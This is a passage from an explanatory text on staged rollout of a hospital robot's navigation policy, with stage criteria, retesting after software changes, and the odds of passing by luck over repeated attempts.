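| One working ward, with an attendant who can stop the robot | 3,000 runs without a hard collision | Above 0.1% | The robot hits anyone hard, or the attendant stops it on more than 2% of runs |
| All wards, with remote monitoring | No end date | Falls as runs accumulate | Anyone is hurt, or near misses double |

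Results from a simulator, or from a test on recordings such as Dejavu, can determine which policies enter the first stage. The second stage would take a month with ten robots each making ten runs a day. Near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them reveals a problem sooner.

Each stage provides evidence mainly about its own conditions. Three hundred clean runs among dummies do not show how the robot reacts to a patient who suddenly steps backwards, so the next stage still needs an attendant. Changing the software also weakens earlier evidence, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. The hospital should repeat at least the stages that the change could affect, and keep the previous policy ready to reinstall.

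After turning back, a team needs to do more than make a quick fix and restart the count, because the chance of passing by luck grows with the number of attempts, as it does with repeated deployment tests. A policy that hits something on 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 clean runs in one attempt, and about a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five attempts if the fixes do not work. The plan should limit the number of attempts or require more clean runs after each failure, and name someone outside the development team who can stop the release.
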